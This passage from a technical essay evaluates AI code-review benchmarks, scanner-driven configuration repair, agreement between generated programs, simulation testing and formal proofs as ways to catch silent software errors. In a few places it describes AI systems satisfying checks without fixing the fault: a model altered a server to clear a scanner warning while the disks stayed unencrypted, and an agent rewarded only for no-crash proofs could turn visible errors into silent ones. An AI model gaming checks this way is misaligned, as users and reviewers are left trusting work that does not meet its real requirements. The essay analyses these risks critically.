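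The post also cites figures from Faros AI, a company that sells tools for measuring engineering teams. Faros reports that with AI tools, developers merged 98% more pull requests, the average pull request grew by 154%, and review time rose by 91%. The first two increases together would mean about five times as much changed code to review.

### Comparing models with human reviewers

Several benchmarks from 2026 test reviewing models on real pull requests, treating the original human reviewers' comments as the correct answers. Recall is the share of the problems raised by the human reviewers that the model also raised, and precision is the share of the model's comments that match a problem the human reviewers raised.

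Kumar's SWE-PRBench gave eight models the diff and a summary of the change for each of 100 pull requests, out of 350 in the dataset. Another model classed each of their comments as confirmed if a human had raised the same problem, plausible if it was true but no human had raised it, or fabricated if it made a false claim or referred to code that wasn't there.

*Code Review Agent Benchmark* (Zhang, Ruan and colleagues, 2026) evaluates review tools without a judge by turning each human comment into a test, for a total of 234 tests. Each test must fail on the original change and pass on the version that resolved the comment. A review tool reads the original change, a coding agent revises the code according to the tool's comments, and the test runs on the result. If the test passes, the tool's review was good enough to get the problem fixed.

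*From Static to Dynamic* (Zheng, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes MCR-Bench, in which each task covers several rounds of review and revision. A model has to find the defects and track which ones the author has already fixed.

| Benchmark | Pull requests | Reviewers tested | Recall | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-PRBench | 100 | 8 models | 21% to 31% | Not listed, but 19% to 42% of comments were fabricated |
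| Code Review Agent Benchmark | 184 | 4 tools | 20% to 32% | Not measured |
| MCR-Bench | 2,269 | 7 models | 34% to 63% | 46% to 63% |

Claude Haiku 4.5 had the best F1 in MCR-Bench, 0.551, followed by GPT-5.2 with 0.542. The higher recall in this benchmark doesn't necessarily mean that its models review better, because they also receive the earlier discussion between reviewers and author, which may already describe a defect that is still open.

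More comments bring more matches but take longer to read. In the tests by Zhang, Ruan and colleagues, Claude Code wrote 1,336 comments (7.3 per pull request) and got 75 tests to pass, or about 18 comments per solved problem. Codex wrote 324 and got 47 to pass, or about 7 per solved problem. The tools also found different things, so the four combined solved 41.5% of the problems, compared with 32.1% for Claude Code, the best single tool.

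In SWE-PRBench, every model scored lower when the prompt included related functions than when it contained the diff alone, whether or not it also included outlines of the tests. Even on problems that required unchanged code from the same file, Claude Sonnet 4.6 fell from 0.22 to 0.10 on Kumar's combined score, which rewards matches and penalises fabrication. Kumar suggests that the added text distracts the models from the changed lines. The result is weak evidence about agents that can open whichever files they need, because the prompts were only 2,000 to 2,500 tokens long and a program chose their contents.

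### Why one score fell from 0.847 to 0.066

A June 2026 study, *Bigger Isn't Always Better* (Kumar, Bararia and Raj), seems to show that reviewing models fail almost completely on real code. It tested five models on 100 small pieces of code with known bugs inserted by a program, and on 50 real pull requests. Claude Haiku 4.5 reached an F1 of 0.847 on the artificial bugs but only 0.066 on the real pull requests, where it still scored highest of the five.

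The two sets differ in length as well as in whether the bugs are real. The artificial changes had a median of 5 lines and the real ones 117. People did not check either set of answers the way they did in the other benchmarks. For the real pull requests, all of which fixed bugs, a program marked every removed or changed block as the location of a bug. The study acknowledges that some of those blocks may be cleanup the developer did while fixing the bug. It also describes no step that reverses the changes, so the models may have reviewed each fix as it was written. In that case, the bug was in the deleted lines, and a reviewer would have been right to find no fault with the new code.

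A better estimate comes from the same study's test on the Martian Code Review Benchmark, which has 50 other real pull requests and 136 human-selected comments. Claude Haiku 4.5 had a precision of 32.6%, a recall of 41.2% and an F1 of 0.364. That F1 is less than half the score for the planted bugs, but more than five times the 0.066 for the first set of real ones. Tests with planted bugs therefore overstate how well models review real code, though probably by much less than the 0.066 suggests.

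The study attributes the drop mainly to diff size. F1 was 0.657 for diffs under 10 lines and 0.043 for those over 150. But none of the artificial changes was longer than 40 lines, and only two of the 102 shortest changes were real, so the data can't separate the effect of length from the effect of the different answers.

The models found about 70% of the security problems, but four of the five found none of the performance problems and the fifth found 4.5%. The performance problems included queries that load a table without a limit, as in KatanaLarp's export. The study's explanation is that a diff doesn't show how much data there will be. With only 16 performance samples, the exact rates mean little, but the explanation fits what KatanaLarp saw when the question included the number of rows.

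Kumar, Bararia and Raj also advise against combining two models, but they base this on a calculation that must be wrong. They report that adding Claude Sonnet 4.6's findings to those of Claude Haiku 4.5 lowered recall from 29.3% to 22.6%. Pooling findings doesn't remove any of them, so it can't lower recall. The study was part of a project by VibeOps, which sells automated code review.

### Correct code that models reject

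A reviewing model can also report faults that aren't there. Jin and Chen tested this in *Are LLMs Reliable Code Reviewers?* (March 2026), using small functions that each came in a correct and a faulty version. The models read one version, without running it, and decided whether it met a description. Some prompts asked only for a yes or no, some also asked for an explanation, and some asked for both an explanation and a corrected version. The table shows the results for three of the five models on HumanEval, a set of 164 short programming problems.

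| Model | Prompt | Correct code rejected | Faulty code accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | Yes or no | 26.2% | 2.4% |
| GPT-4o | With explanation | 58.5% | 0% |
| GPT-4o | With explanation and fix | 73.2% | 0% |
| Claude 4.5 Sonnet | Yes or no | 26.2% | 2.4% |
| Claude 4.5 Sonnet | With explanation | 34.1% | 1.2% |
| Claude 4.5 Sonnet | With explanation and fix | 36.0% | 0.6% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | Yes or no | 25.6% | 8.5% |
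| Gemini 2.0 Flash | With explanation | 23.2% | 7.3% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | With explanation and fix | 34.1% | 5.5% |

When asked to explain and repair the code, GPT-4o stopped accepting faulty functions but also rejected nearly three-quarters of the correct ones. A prompt that asks for a fix implies that something needs fixing, much as KatanaLarp's pointed questions did.

Half of the functions in this test were faulty, which makes the warnings look more reliable than they would be in use. Suppose only 100 of 1,000 functions are faulty. With the yes-or-no prompt, GPT-4o would flag about 98 of them and 236 of the correct ones, so 29% of its warnings would be right. With the longest prompt, it would flag all 100 faulty functions and 659 correct ones, and only 13% would be right. Developers who see that many false warnings may well dismiss real ones too.

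Jin and Chen also categorized 4,190 of the models' explanations for rejecting correct code. In 48.2%, the model claimed the logic was wrong, often without giving an input that would prove it. In 14.1%, it added a requirement that wasn't in the description.

Reviewers also find many silent errors by adding requirements that the written description leaves out. Nobody tells the reviewer of a retry function that 1,000 clients will use it, or the reviewer of a login file that tokens must stop working when they expire. A model that checked only against the written description would miss both problems. HumanEval's descriptions are complete enough that an added requirement is usually a false alarm, but in a real system it may be the most valuable comment in the review. The model needs to know about the system to tell whether an added requirement is a false alarm or a real one.

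The models in this experiment judged short functions and could not run them. Neither Jin and Chen nor the pull-request benchmarks tested a model from the second half of 2026, so their rates do not describe Claude Fable 5.2 or GPT-6.2 Astra.

### Why human comments are an imperfect standard

Suppose a change contains four real faults and its human reviewers noticed one. If a benchmark treats the reviewers' comments as the correct answers, a model that reports the other three faults scores zero on both recall and precision, even though it found three faults that would have reached users.

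Zhang, Ruan and colleagues read 92 comments that the four tools had written on six pull requests and judged 77 (84%) useful. The tools therefore scored low on the benchmark partly because they comment on different things than people do. However, the researchers also counted suggestions for improvement as useful, so the 84% isn't the share of comments that identified real faults.

Most human review comments also don't address whether the code works. In MCR-Bench, about 65% of the defects concern names, comments, layout, structure or missing tests, and 35% concern what the program does. Less than 1% are critical, meaning they cause crashes, lost data or severe memory leaks. A model could score well by imitating reviewers' preferences about names while missing every fault that matters in production.

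Reviewers may also prefer one of several possible fixes. In a pull request to PostHog, an analytics program, a new database field could hold at most 200 characters. The human reviewer asked for a field type without a limit. Claude Code warned that the limit could silently cut off long names, but suggested raising it to 400. The test for this comment searches the code for the name of the unlimited type, so Claude Code's review failed. Of the benchmark's 234 tests, 192 inspect the text of the code in this way, and the other 42 run the code. Three of the four tools solved 38.1% of those 42, and the fourth solved 31.0%.

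The human score of 100% in the same benchmark does not measure skill, because Zhang, Ruan and colleagues kept only the human comments that a coding agent could use to make the test pass. Two reviewers often disagree about the same change, as METR saw when maintainers rejected fixes that their own projects had already merged.

For silent errors, the benchmark's most serious gap is in its choice of pull requests. To keep only well-reviewed code, Zheng and colleagues removed every change that was later found to have introduced a bug. Human reviewers had missed the faults in those changes, so the benchmark can measure how closely a model matches human reviewers, but not whether it catches faults they miss.

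A better test of that would keep those changes and use the later bug reports as the correct answers. It would also pair each faulty change with its corrected version, as Jin and Chen did, so that flagging everything would not improve a model's score. If human reviewers then searched the same changes for faults, given the same open question, the results would show whether a model's review adds anything to a person's.

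## Which tools catch these errors, and what gets past them?

Reviewers find faults more reliably when they have been told what to look for, and a program can run the same check on every change. In order of effort, these tools range from a few lines of code that compare two settings to a mathematical proof that covers every possible input. Most of them check only the requirements somebody has stated, so they can miss an error that breaks an unstated one.

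### A check that runs at startup

A schema lists the fields of a configuration file and the values that each field may have:

```
heartbeat_interval_seconds: integer from 5 to 30
heartbeat_timeout_seconds: integer from 20 to 120
```

A schema that checks each field of a configuration file separately can miss a timeout that is too short for the heartbeat interval. On a network that can lose two heartbeats in a row and varies delivery times by 2 seconds, an interval of 5 seconds works with a timeout of 20 seconds, and an interval of 30 works with a timeout of 120. Any ranges that allow both of these configurations also allow an interval of 30 with a timeout of 20, which raises a false alarm between every two heartbeats.

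A startup check can compare the two values:

```
def check_heartbeat(c):
    silence = (c.max_lost_in_a_row + 1) * c.interval + c.delay_variation
    if c.timeout <= silence:
        raise ConfigError(f"timeout must exceed {silence} seconds")
    if c.timeout > c.max_detection_delay:
        raise ConfigError("timeout is too long to detect failures in time")
```

With an interval of 10 seconds and a timeout of 30, the program does not start and reports that the timeout must exceed 32 seconds. Without these six lines, the error would go unreported. To write them, somebody also has to specify how many lost heartbeats the system must survive.

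If that number is wrong, the check passes and the system still fails. The check also needs both values, and the sender's interval may be in another team's repository. The sender can include its interval in each heartbeat so that the receiver can run the check. A program can also compute one value from the other, as RavenDB does, although a mistake in the formula then affects every installation.

The larger problem is that somebody has to think of each relation. *Configuration Validation with Large Language Models* (Lian, Chen and colleagues, 2023) lists 566 settings for one version of Hadoop's file system, which makes 159,895 pairs. Most pairs are unrelated, but no list shows which ones are related.

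### Repairs that satisfy a scanner

A rule scanner such as Checkov comes with hundreds of checks for infrastructure files, including whether disk encryption is turned on. Two studies from September 2026 tested whether models can repair the faults that scanners report.

*IaC-Guard-V* (Chauhan, 2026) tested repairs on 50 Terraform files and 20 Kubernetes files from Checkov's test suite, each chosen because it broke a different rule. A repair counted as successful if the file still parsed and Checkov reported neither the original fault nor a new one. The table shows the success rates for Terraform.

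| Model | Asked to fix the file | Told which rule it broke | Told, with up to two retries after feedback |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 46% | 34% | 92% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 44% | 32% | 68% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 50% | 42% | 70% |

Every Terraform repair parsed, including the wrong ones. In one case, Checkov reported that a server's disks were unencrypted, and Claude Sonnet 4.6 responded by removing the server's public internet address. A reviewer might well approve that change because it looks like a security improvement, but it left the disks unencrypted. The model added the encryption setting after Checkov reported the fault again.

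The first column probably understates what the models can do, because the request did not name the fault and a model that fixed a different weakness in the same file failed the test. But naming the rule made the results worse. Chauhan attributes this partly to the required answer format and partly to models repairing one resource but leaving the same fault in another resource in the same file.

The rates in the third column overstate the models' success, because Checkov both supplied the feedback and checked the result. They show that a model can pass a scanner's checks once it has the scanner's output. Nobody deployed the files, and a model could meet all three criteria by deleting the faulty resource from a file that contains others.

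*Kubernetes Misconfigurations in the Wild* (Ghorab, Abdel Latif and Saied, 2026) tested six models on 13,495 faults in 10,000 Kubernetes files. GPT-5.4 did best, correcting 44.4% of the faults when it received only the file, 89.9% when the prompt named the type of fault, and 90.6% when the prompt also described it. The rate rose to 98.6% when Kubecurity, a program that repairs a file's structure according to the official Kubernetes schema, ran before and after the model.

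Here "corrected" means that the file fits the schema and that three scanners no longer find a fault in it. Ghorab and colleagues acknowledge that this does not guarantee that the program still behaves correctly when it runs. Suppose a scanner reports that a program has no liveness probe, the regular check that Kubernetes uses to find and restart programs that have stopped responding. A model might add this one (an invented example):

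```
livenessProbe:
  httpGet:
    path: /health
    port: 8080
  periodSeconds: 10
  failureThreshold: 3
```

Kubernetes now sends the program a request every 10 seconds and restarts it after three failures in a row. If the program needs a minute to load its data, it fails three checks within about 30 seconds, so Kubernetes keeps restarting it before it is ready. The scanner's warning has disappeared, but a program that used to work no longer starts. If loading takes 15 seconds today and 40 seconds next year, the program won't fail until next year.

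A scanner's rules have to suit every project, so they can require a probe but can't determine how long a particular program needs to start. Many scanner warnings also matter little. In another part of the study, Ghorab and colleagues found that 60.2% of the distinct faults in public Kubernetes files were of low severity and 1.5% were of high severity. A team that lets a model clear every warning therefore makes many changes of little value, and each one can break something.

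### Asking a model to check the configuration

A model can look for conflicts that no rule covers. Lian and colleagues built Ciri, a program that questions a language model about a configuration file in four steps:

1. It puts four example files in the prompt, three with a mistake and one without, each followed by the correct answer.
2. It searches the software's source code for the names of the settings and adds a relevant passage. For example, a line that splits a value at a colon and uses the second part as a port shows what the value has to look like.
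3. It asks whether the new file contains mistakes, names the software and its version, and requires a list of faulty settings with reasons.
4. It repeats the question several times and keeps the most frequent answer.

In tests, GPT-3.5 missed more mistakes when it was given only faulty examples, and raised more false alarms when it was given only valid ones.

Ciri, using Claude 3 Opus, found 45 of 51 real misconfigurations, made one incorrect report, and took 20 to 60 seconds per file. Running the software's own tests with each configuration found 41 and took 20 to 230 minutes. Ciri also caught some invalid values that the tests missed because the software had silently replaced them with defaults. But the 51 cases came from a public dataset released in 2020, so the models may have seen some of them in training.

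Lian and colleagues also planted mistakes in configuration files for ten systems. The table shows the average F1 for five kinds of mistake.

| Mistake | GPT-4 Turbo | Claude 3 Opus |
|---|---|---|
| A value of the wrong type | 0.85 | 0.85 |
| A port number outside the valid range | 0.84 | 0.80 |
| Two values in the wrong relation | 0.54 | 0.46 |
| A setting that belongs to another version | 0.21 | 0.36 |
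| A setting that depends on another that is off | 0.09 | 0.04 |

Both models did well on mistakes that a schema could catch and much worse on constraints between settings, where a checker would be most useful. Three of the real misconfigurations that Claude 3 Opus missed also involved such constraints. In an example of the last row, a file sets how often the database HBase renews its security keys even though authentication is off.

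False alarms were common. Across the planted files and their valid counterparts, Claude 3 Opus had a precision of 0.45 for individual settings, so more than half of the settings it flagged were correct. In one example, GPT-3.5 rejected an error rate of 0.01 because the setting's description suggested a percentage, although the software takes a fraction. The models were also more likely to flag settings that appear often on the web, whether or not those settings were wrong.

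Constraints can also link settings in different programs. *A Methodology for Evaluating RAG Systems* (Simon, Mailach and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of a Java web application whose port appears in both its configuration and its Dockerfile, which describes how to package it. If someone changes the port to 9090 only in the configuration, the application starts, but traffic may still go to 8080, where nothing is listening.

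Tools that search for links between settings often report false ones, because two settings can have the same value by coincidence. For example, a timeout of 30 seconds and a page size of 30 items are unrelated. Simon and colleagues gave models relevant documents to help them tell real links from accidental ones, but in some comparisons a model without the documents did better. They also studied the system's failures and improved it, which raised its accuracy significantly.

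The models in both studies date from 2024 or earlier, so these scores don't measure current models. Ciri also uses a broad question, whether there are any mistakes in the file. The question KatanaLarp used in reviews was equally open, and models rarely named faults that they could explain when asked directly. A team could instead have a model propose constraints once, let an engineer confirm them, and turn each one into a startup check. The engineer would then spend time on a false alarm once, rather than on every change.

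### When repeated answers disagree

Rules and checkers need some description of correct code. Valentin, Madadi and colleagues (2026), in *Incoherence as Oracle-less Measure of Error in LLM-Based Code Generation*, propose a method that works without one. A model writes the same function several times, and a program runs all the versions on the same inputs. If two versions give different outputs, at least one of them is wrong.

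Suppose the task is to calculate how many pages a list needs at ten items per page, and the model writes two kinds of solution:

```
def pages_a(items):
    return ceil(items / 10)      # round up

def pages_b(items):
    return items // 10 + 1       # round down, then add one
```

| Items | `pages_a` | `pages_b` |
|---|---|---|
| 7 | 1 | 1 |
| 20 | 2 | 3 |
| 25 | 3 | 3 |

The two give the same result unless the number of items is a multiple of ten, in which case `pages_b` adds an empty page. Both would pass a test with 7 and 25 items.

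The incoherence I is the probability that two independently generated programs give different outputs on a random input. The error E is the probability that one generated program gives a wrong output. Two programs can disagree only if the first is wrong or the second is wrong, and each of these has probability E, so

I ≤ 2E

If 70% of the model's programs are like `pages_a` and 30% are like `pages_b`, two random programs have a 42% chance (2 × 0.7 × 0.3) of being different kinds. For lists of 0 to 99 items, the two kinds disagree on one input in ten, so I = 4.2% and the error must be at least 2.1%. The actual error is 3%, since 30% of the programs are wrong on a tenth of the inputs. The method can show that some programs are wrong, but not which version is right.

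Valentin and colleagues tested 16 models on two sets of short Python tasks, with ten programs per task and 1,000 generated inputs. Disagreement between the programs' outputs exposed an average of 69% of the tasks with errors in one set and 66% in the other. For GPT-4o on the first set, two programs per task exposed 40% of the tasks with errors, ten exposed 72% and fifty exposed 81%. Going from two programs per task to fifty raised the cost for the whole set from $1.76 to $43.95.

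The method produces no false alarms as long as each task has exactly one right answer. But if a request doesn't specify the order of a list, for example, two correct programs can return different lists. Agreement is much weaker evidence of correctness than disagreement is of error. On the first set, the average error was 30% overall and still 19% on tasks where all the programs agreed.

#### Ten programs with the same mistake

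*Underspecification does not imply Incoherence* (Richter and Papadakis, July 2026) measures how often a model's programs agree on a wrong answer. One task asks for the largest value in a list that mixes numbers and text. For the list 3, 4.5, "pear", Claude Sonnet 4.5's programs would all return 4.5, because they look for the largest number. The task's tests expect the largest integer, which is 3. Because the programs agree, comparing them with each other doesn't reveal the error.

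Each of three models generated ten programs per task. All ten programs behaved alike and were wrong on 10% to 16% of the tasks in MBPP, a set of simple Python exercises, and on 18% to 32% of the tasks in LiveCodeBench, a set of contest problems. When the MBPP descriptions were ambiguous, incomplete or contradictory, the share rose to between 23% and 55%.

"Wrong" here means different from what the original author wanted. The description of the mixed list doesn't rule out 4.5, and a careful person might have chosen it too. But a person might also have asked for clarification, and the comparison is meant to show when asking is necessary.

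Richter and Papadakis also tested that use. GPT-4.1-mini asked a simulated user a question whenever its programs disagreed, and wrote new programs after each answer. On the ambiguous MBPP tasks, this raised the share of correct solutions from 36.4% to 51.3%, compared with about 76% for the original descriptions. But for 23% of the tasks, the model returned a wrong solution without asking anything. Its questions could also miss the real problem, because they came from differences between its own programs. For example, if two wrong programs differ only in how they treat an empty list, the model asks about empty lists and not about the error both programs share.

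Generating more programs helps only up to a point. If all k programs agree, one can rule out with confidence 1 − δ that the model produces a different reading more than a share ε of the time, provided that

(1 − ε)ᵏ ≤ δ

For ε = 1% and δ = 5%, k is about 300. Richter and Papadakis estimate that this would cost $391 for the 378 MBPP tasks with Claude Sonnet 4.5. Even then, the result would show only that the model almost always follows the same reading, which may be wrong.

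Comparing outputs also misses faults that don't change the output, such as a slow database lookup or a lock that covers only one process. Ten generated files may all set a 30-second timeout because that value is common, even if it is wrong for the system.

### A month of heartbeats in a few seconds

Simulation testing runs a whole system in an environment where the tester controls the clock, the network and the disks. The simulator keeps a list of future events, such as "the heartbeat arrives" or "the timeout expires", and in outline does this:

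```
while events:
    time, action = events.take_earliest()
    clock.now = time
    action()
```

The clock jumps straight to the next event, so a five-minute timeout takes no real time. The simulator also drops or delays random messages and makes random disk writes fail. All this randomness comes from one number, called a seed. Rerunning the test with the same seed reproduces the failure at the same moment, so a developer or an agent can trace its cause.

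With a 10-second heartbeat interval and a 30-second timeout on a network that loses 1% of heartbeats, a ten-minute test almost never shows a false alarm. A simulated month contains 259,200 heartbeats and about 13 false alarms, and a simulator that handles 100,000 heartbeats a second runs it in under three seconds. A test with a fake clock could find the same fault, but its author would have to think of losing two heartbeats in a row, while the simulator produces such combinations by chance.

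#### Datadog's two systems

The monitoring company Datadog used simulation on two systems that coding agents wrote. *Closing the verification loop*, by Keles, Menon and colleagues, describes the first, redis-rust, a replacement for the in-memory database Redis. Claude Code with Opus 4.5 produced a working server within a few hours. It compiled and passed its tests, but many details were subtly wrong. For example, its error messages differed from Redis's in ways that seemed reasonable, but other programs may depend on the exact wording.

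The team added checks one at a time, each because something had got past the previous ones. They first ran a simple table of keys and values beside the server and compared the two after every operation. This caught wrong answers but not faults that depend on timing, so they added simulation with injected faults. Later they sent the server a copy of a real Redis cluster's traffic, and only then noticed that the server used eight times as much memory as Redis, partly because it reserved large buffers at startup. A simulation that checks only answers would not have exposed this problem. The agent then cut memory use by 87%, close to Redis's level.

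The second system, Helix, stores and passes on streams of messages and is compatible with Kafka. Its first version also compiled and passed its unit tests. Simulation then found a fault that could lose data. This sketch, which is not Datadog's code, shows the idea:

```
def save(self):
    batch = self.waiting
    self.waiting = []        # forget the messages
    disk.write(batch)        # if this fails, they are gone
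```

As long as the disk works, the order of the last two lines doesn't matter. When the simulator made a write fail, Helix had already dropped its copy and never retried the write. Keles and colleagues write that the fix was obvious once the simulation found the fault, and that a reviewer could easily have missed it.

The team first required each component to pass with 500 seeds and later ran 10 million seeds across all components. A fault that appears in one run out of 500 on average still has a 37% chance of not appearing in 500 runs. Each run took about 5 seconds, so 10 million runs take about 19 months of computing time and have to be done in parallel.

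A simulation also needs invariants, which are conditions that must always hold. One of Helix's was that a consumer can read every message the system has acknowledged. Keles and colleagues estimate that this approach takes two to three times as much mental effort as writing the code. They warn that incomplete invariants can produce "automated confidence in incorrect behavior", and use measurements from running systems to find what the invariants leave out.

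Datadog is describing its own work, and it sells the kind of monitoring it recommends. Both systems ran in a staging environment, which resembles production. Datadog does not report how many faults the simulation missed.

#### A heartbeat that changes the leader's term

Antithesis, which sells simulation testing, used its product on implementations of Raft, a method that lets several machines agree on the order of commands. Lim, a technical writer there, reports that Antithesis found bugs in every implementation it tested, including HashiCorp Raft, which has run in widely used infrastructure software for years.

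In the test, three machines received random commands, and each computed a short code from every command and its previous state. After the same number of commands, all three codes had to match. In one run the codes matched for 243 commands, and then one machine applied a different 244th command from the other two.

The cause was the way HashiCorp Raft handles heartbeats. Raft divides time into numbered terms with at most one leader each, and a heartbeat carries the leader's term. HashiCorp Raft handles most messages one after another in a main thread, but it handles heartbeats in a separate thread, presumably so that a busy machine does not miss one and start a needless election. The failure goes like this, with invented term numbers:

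1. Machine A believes it leads term 7. Machine B has already won term 8, but A does not know this yet.
2. A client sends A the command X, and A's main thread starts to prepare an entry for it.
3. B's heartbeat arrives, and A's other thread changes A's term to 8.
4. The main thread labels X with term 8 and sends it to the other machines.
5. B puts a different command, Y, in the same position, also with term 8.

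Both entries now look valid, so some machines apply X and others apply Y, and their data differ from then on without any error message. This happens only if step 3 falls within the tiny interval between steps 2 and 4, which an ordinary test would almost never hit. Antithesis's report from a one-hour run shows violations of this kind.

Another bug appears long after its cause. If a leader loses its position while handing leadership to another machine, its "transfer in progress" flag stays set. The machine then works normally as a follower. If it becomes leader again, perhaps weeks later, it refuses every request until someone restarts it.

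These bugs show what simulation can find in mature software, but they aren't evidence about code written by models. The test also checked only that the machines agreed and kept making progress. The test would still have passed if all three machines had applied the same wrong discount to every order.

Raft's core design has a machine-checked proof, but the proof doesn't cover the code that implements it. According to Lim and colleagues at Antithesis, the formal description assumes that each machine completes one operation before it starts the next, and HashiCorp's separate heartbeat thread breaks that assumption. The description also leaves out leadership transfers and the copying of a complete state to another machine, where the other two bugs were.

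### Proofs about every input

Formal verification can also apply to the code itself. An engineer or a model states a property in precise terms and writes a proof that the program always has it, and a small program called a proof checker confirms each step. For the page calculation, one might prove that there is always enough room for all the items:

pages × 10 ≥ items

Rounding up never gives less than items ÷ 10, so `pages_a` has this property for every number of items. One line of algebra covers more cases than any set of tests could. But `pages_b` has the property too, because an empty extra page leaves even more room. To exclude it, one has to state a second property, that the last page is not empty:

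(pages − 1) × 10 < items

For 20 items, `pages_b` gives (3 − 1) × 10 = 20, which is not less than 20, so the proof fails. If a team stated only the first property, the proof would succeed even though the program is wrong.

Kleppmann (2025), in *Prediction*, points out that it doesn't matter if a language model writes nonsense in a proof, because the proof checker rejects it and the agent has to try again. Kleppmann would rather have a model prove that its code is correct than have people review the code, and expects models to make such proofs much cheaper.

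Ten months later, models were doing this on a large scale. Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) describes a project with the company Theorem in which Claude proved security properties of 123 open-source libraries and found bugs that had escaped detection for years. The proofs run to 180 million lines (Smith, 2026, *Claude Writes 180 Million Lines of Proofs to Verify 123 Open Source*). That is about 1.5 million lines per library, too many for anyone to review, so confidence in the proofs depends on the checker.

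The libraries belong to Google's OSS-Fuzz project, and each has small test programs that pass inputs to it. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026) reports that Claude proved that 239 of these programs exit normally on every input under 64 megabytes, without a crash, a memory error or a failed assertion (a condition that the programmer wrote into the code). Testing could not establish this, because there are more than 2 to the power of 500 million such inputs.

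The proofs are about the compiled code, the instructions a processor runs, so they avoid the gap between design and code that let the Raft bugs through. But they assume a mathematical model of a RISC-V processor and of Linux. They also cover only about two test programs per library, so they guarantee nothing for an application that calls the library in another way. The test programs use a single thread, and HashiCorp Raft's heartbeat bug needs two threads to occur.

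More importantly for silent errors, the property being proved is that the program does not crash. The function that returns an exchange rate of 1.0 whenever the rates service is down would satisfy it. A version that stopped with an error message would be safer but might not satisfy it. If a team rewards an agent only for proofs of this kind, the agent can succeed by turning visible errors into silent ones.

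A team can prove a property about timing, such as that the receiver never declares a healthy sender dead as long as the network loses at most two heartbeats in a row and delivery times vary by at most 2 seconds. If the sender sends a heartbeat every 10 seconds, the proof would fail for a timeout of 30 seconds and succeed for 33. But the limits of two lost heartbeats and 2 seconds are assumptions about a real network, and somebody has to measure them. If the network loses three heartbeats in a row, the receiver will declare a working machine dead even though the proof is valid.
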